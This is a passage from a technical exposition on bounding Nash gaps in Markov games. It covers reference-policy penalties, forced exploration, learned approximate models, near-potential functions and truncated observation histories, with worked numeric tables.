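Adding the two inequalities cancels $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and leaves $u(\pi_1,m_2)-u(m_1,\pi_2)$ on the right. This is at most $\varepsilon$, since the duality gap allows for the best deviations against the reference strategies. The two divergences therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon/\eta$. Pinsker's inequality converts them to L1 distances, and with payoffs in $[-1,1]$ the duality gap of the new strategies is at most

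$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}.$$

This bound falls as the penalty gets stronger, whereas the bound for an entropy bonus rises. The entropy argument also applies here and shows that player $i$'s gain is at most $\eta$ times the divergence of its best response from $m_i$. If the reference strategies give every action a probability of at least $m_{\min}$, the duality gap is at most $2\eta\log(1/m_{\min})$. If the reference strategies are uniform and both players have the same number of actions, this equals the entropy bound summed over both players.

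The next table compares the two bounds for a reference gap of $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $m_{\min}=0.05$. The largest possible duality gap is 2.

| Penalty strength $\eta$ | Bound from the reference gap | Bound from the size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 5.99 (empty) |

Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller one. The bound from the reference gap requires an upper bound on the reference policy's exploitability, which we rarely have in a large game. It also never falls below $\varepsilon$, so it can bound the harm from further training but cannot show an improvement.

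Kubicek and colleagues prove the result only for strategies that describe a player's behavior in the whole game at once. If each state had a separate penalty, player 1's deviation could change which states the players reach, and therefore how much penalty player 2 incurs. Player 2's penalties would then no longer cancel in the proof.

The guarantee also does not extend from the current position to the whole game if training assumes that the opponent followed the reference policy up to that point. Kubicek and colleagues show this in rock-paper-scissors with slightly biased reference policies. The best reply to a biased opponent is to always play the same action, which is fully exploitable. The retrained policy came closer to this reply when the penalties were weaker.

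### Forced exploration

Learners often have to choose random actions some of the time so that they keep collecting data. Suppose each player chooses a policy $\varphi_i$ but actually plays

$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\xi)\,\varphi_i(\cdot\mid s)+\xi\,\mathrm{uniform}.$$

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove that if no player can gain by changing $\varphi_i$, then no player can gain more than

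$$\frac{2\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

by changing to any policy, including one that does not explore.

This also follows from our earlier bound on value changes. Adding exploration to a player's deviation changes its policy by an L1 distance of at most $2\xi$, which lowers its value by at most $2\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$. The deviation with exploration cannot have a higher value than $\pi_i$, so the deviation without exploration can improve on $\pi_i$ by at most $2\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $|A_i|$ actions, the distance is at most $2\xi(1-1/|A_i|)$, so the bound is half as large for two actions.

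At $\xi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the general bound is 2. It becomes vacuous when $\xi$ is at least $1-\gamma$, meaning that a player explores about once or more per effective horizon. The bound from the side-by-side argument in the section on policy distance remains useful past this threshold. At $\xi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it gives about 100 out of a possible 200.

The loss can be close to these bounds if random actions are dangerous. Suppose the traveller from the bridge example has one safe bridge, and the only other action is to drive into the river. With $\xi=0.01$, the traveller drives into the river with probability 0.005 at each step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the traveller loses 0.957 as a result, compared with a bound of 1 for two actions.

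Turning exploration off after training weakens the guarantee. Each player's opponents also change their policies, so both the value of the deviation and the player's current value can shift. For two players, applying the bound on value changes to both values gives $8\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$, four times the bound for the exploring policies.

Exploration can also rule out equilibria that depend on never reaching a state. In the running example, exploration makes both players enter at A with positive probability, so they sometimes reach B. In any equilibrium among exploring players, both must therefore choose between their two actions at B with equal probability, which excludes the tested policy.

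Exploration also makes the mismatch coefficient finite, though often very large. With $\xi=0.01$ and two actions, a column player that enters only when exploring does so with probability 0.005. If the row player always enters, the coefficient is 200. If the column player had to make three such choices in a row to reach B, the coefficient would be 8 million.

Donmez and colleagues also give a learning method in which each player observes the state and its own rewards but not the other players' actions. In two-player zero-sum games, and in games where all players have the same expected reward, the Nash gap eventually becomes no larger than the bound given above. Their proof assumes that every joint action can lead from any state to any other in one step, which is not true of the running example or most board games.

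### Learned models and other approximate games

Sometimes a learner solves an approximate version of the game instead of the real one. Suppose its model has rewards within $e_r$ of the true ones, and transition probabilities within an L1 distance of $e_P$, for every state and joint action. Donmez and colleagues' proof uses an identity for comparing two policies that also lets us compare one policy in two games. If $\hat V_i^\pi$ is the value in the model, the difference $V_i^\pi-\hat V_i^\pi$ is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path of play in the real game. Each error is at most $e_r+\gamma e_P/(1-\gamma)$, since a wrong transition can change the whole future value. So

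$$\big|V_i^\pi(\mu)-\hat V_i^\pi(\mu)\big|\le\frac{e_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A deviation gain is a difference between two values, and the model can be wrong about both. An exact equilibrium of the model therefore has a Nash gap in the real game of at most

$$\frac{2e_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma\,e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 2 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 200, which is the ceiling.

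The next table shows how small each quantity must be to guarantee a gain of at most 1. It assumes that all other errors are 0 and, for the residual, that the concentrability coefficient is 1.

| Quantity | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average total Bellman residual | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Entropy bonus $\tau$, four actions | 0.072 | 0.0072 |
| Exploration rate $\xi$ | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
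| Transition error $e_P$ | 0.0056 | 0.00005 |

Estimating transitions this accurately takes a lot of data. With 100 possible next states, reducing the expected L1 error to 0.01 can take about a million samples for each state and joint action. The model must also be accurate in any state a deviating player might reach, and data from ordinary play may not cover those states.

Another approach is to compare the game with a potential game, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its own policy. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, define a near-potential function $\Phi$. When one player changes its policy by an L2 distance $D$ over all states and actions, the change in $\Phi$ is within $\kappa D$ of the change in that player's value. A policy that maximises $\Phi$ from every state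 to within $\varepsilon$ has a Nash gap of at most

$$\kappa\sqrt{2|S|}+\varepsilon,$$

since a deviation can raise $\Phi$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and no policy change is larger than $\sqrt{2|S|}$.

Every finite Markov game has such a function, but the bound may be uninformative. If we set $\Phi=0$, every policy maximises it, so the bound is the same for good and bad policies. Maheshwari and colleagues give $\kappa=1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for this choice, which is slightly too small because converting from L1 to L2 distance requires an extra factor of $\sqrt{|A_i|}$. With one state, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the corrected bound is 200, ten times the ceiling. The method is therefore useful only if we can find a $\Phi$ with a much smaller $\kappa$.

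### Truncated histories

When players cannot see the state and act on their observation histories, the number of possible histories grows without limit. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) restrict players to the last $\ell$ pieces of shared information and the last $\ell$ pieces of their own private information, which turns the problem into a finite Markov game. They prove that any Nash equilibrium of the truncated game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original, with $\varepsilon$ falling to 0 as $\ell$ grows.

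The proof has the same two parts as the proof of the bound for a learned model. It shows that a deviating player loses little by using only recent information, and that a policy's value in the truncated game is close to its value in the original. Both parts rely on forgetting conditions, which require old information to have less and less influence on what players believe about the present. These conditions are plausible for information about the position of a moving target, but not for a card that a player saw once and still holds.

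Discounting alone gives a bound without these conditions if the truncated game matches the original for the first $\ell$ steps, while the players still remember everything. Later steps can change any value by at most $2\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$. Counting this once for the deviation and once for the current policy gives a Nash gap of at most

$$\frac{4\gamma^\ell}{1-\gamma}.$$

To guarantee a gap of at most 1, the window must cover 36 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 597 at $\gamma=0.99$.

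Windows this long are impractical. In Sang and Maheshwari's finite game, an action is a plan that specifies what to do for each possible private window. If a player receives one of two private signals at each step and has two possible moves, a window of three steps allows 256 plans, and a window of five allows about 4.3 billion. The forgetting conditions help because they can justify much shorter windows.

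Sang and Maheshwari also assume that the same shared information leads to the same beliefs about the hidden state and private information, whatever policies the players use. This assumption fails in poker, where what a bet reveals depends on the player's policy.
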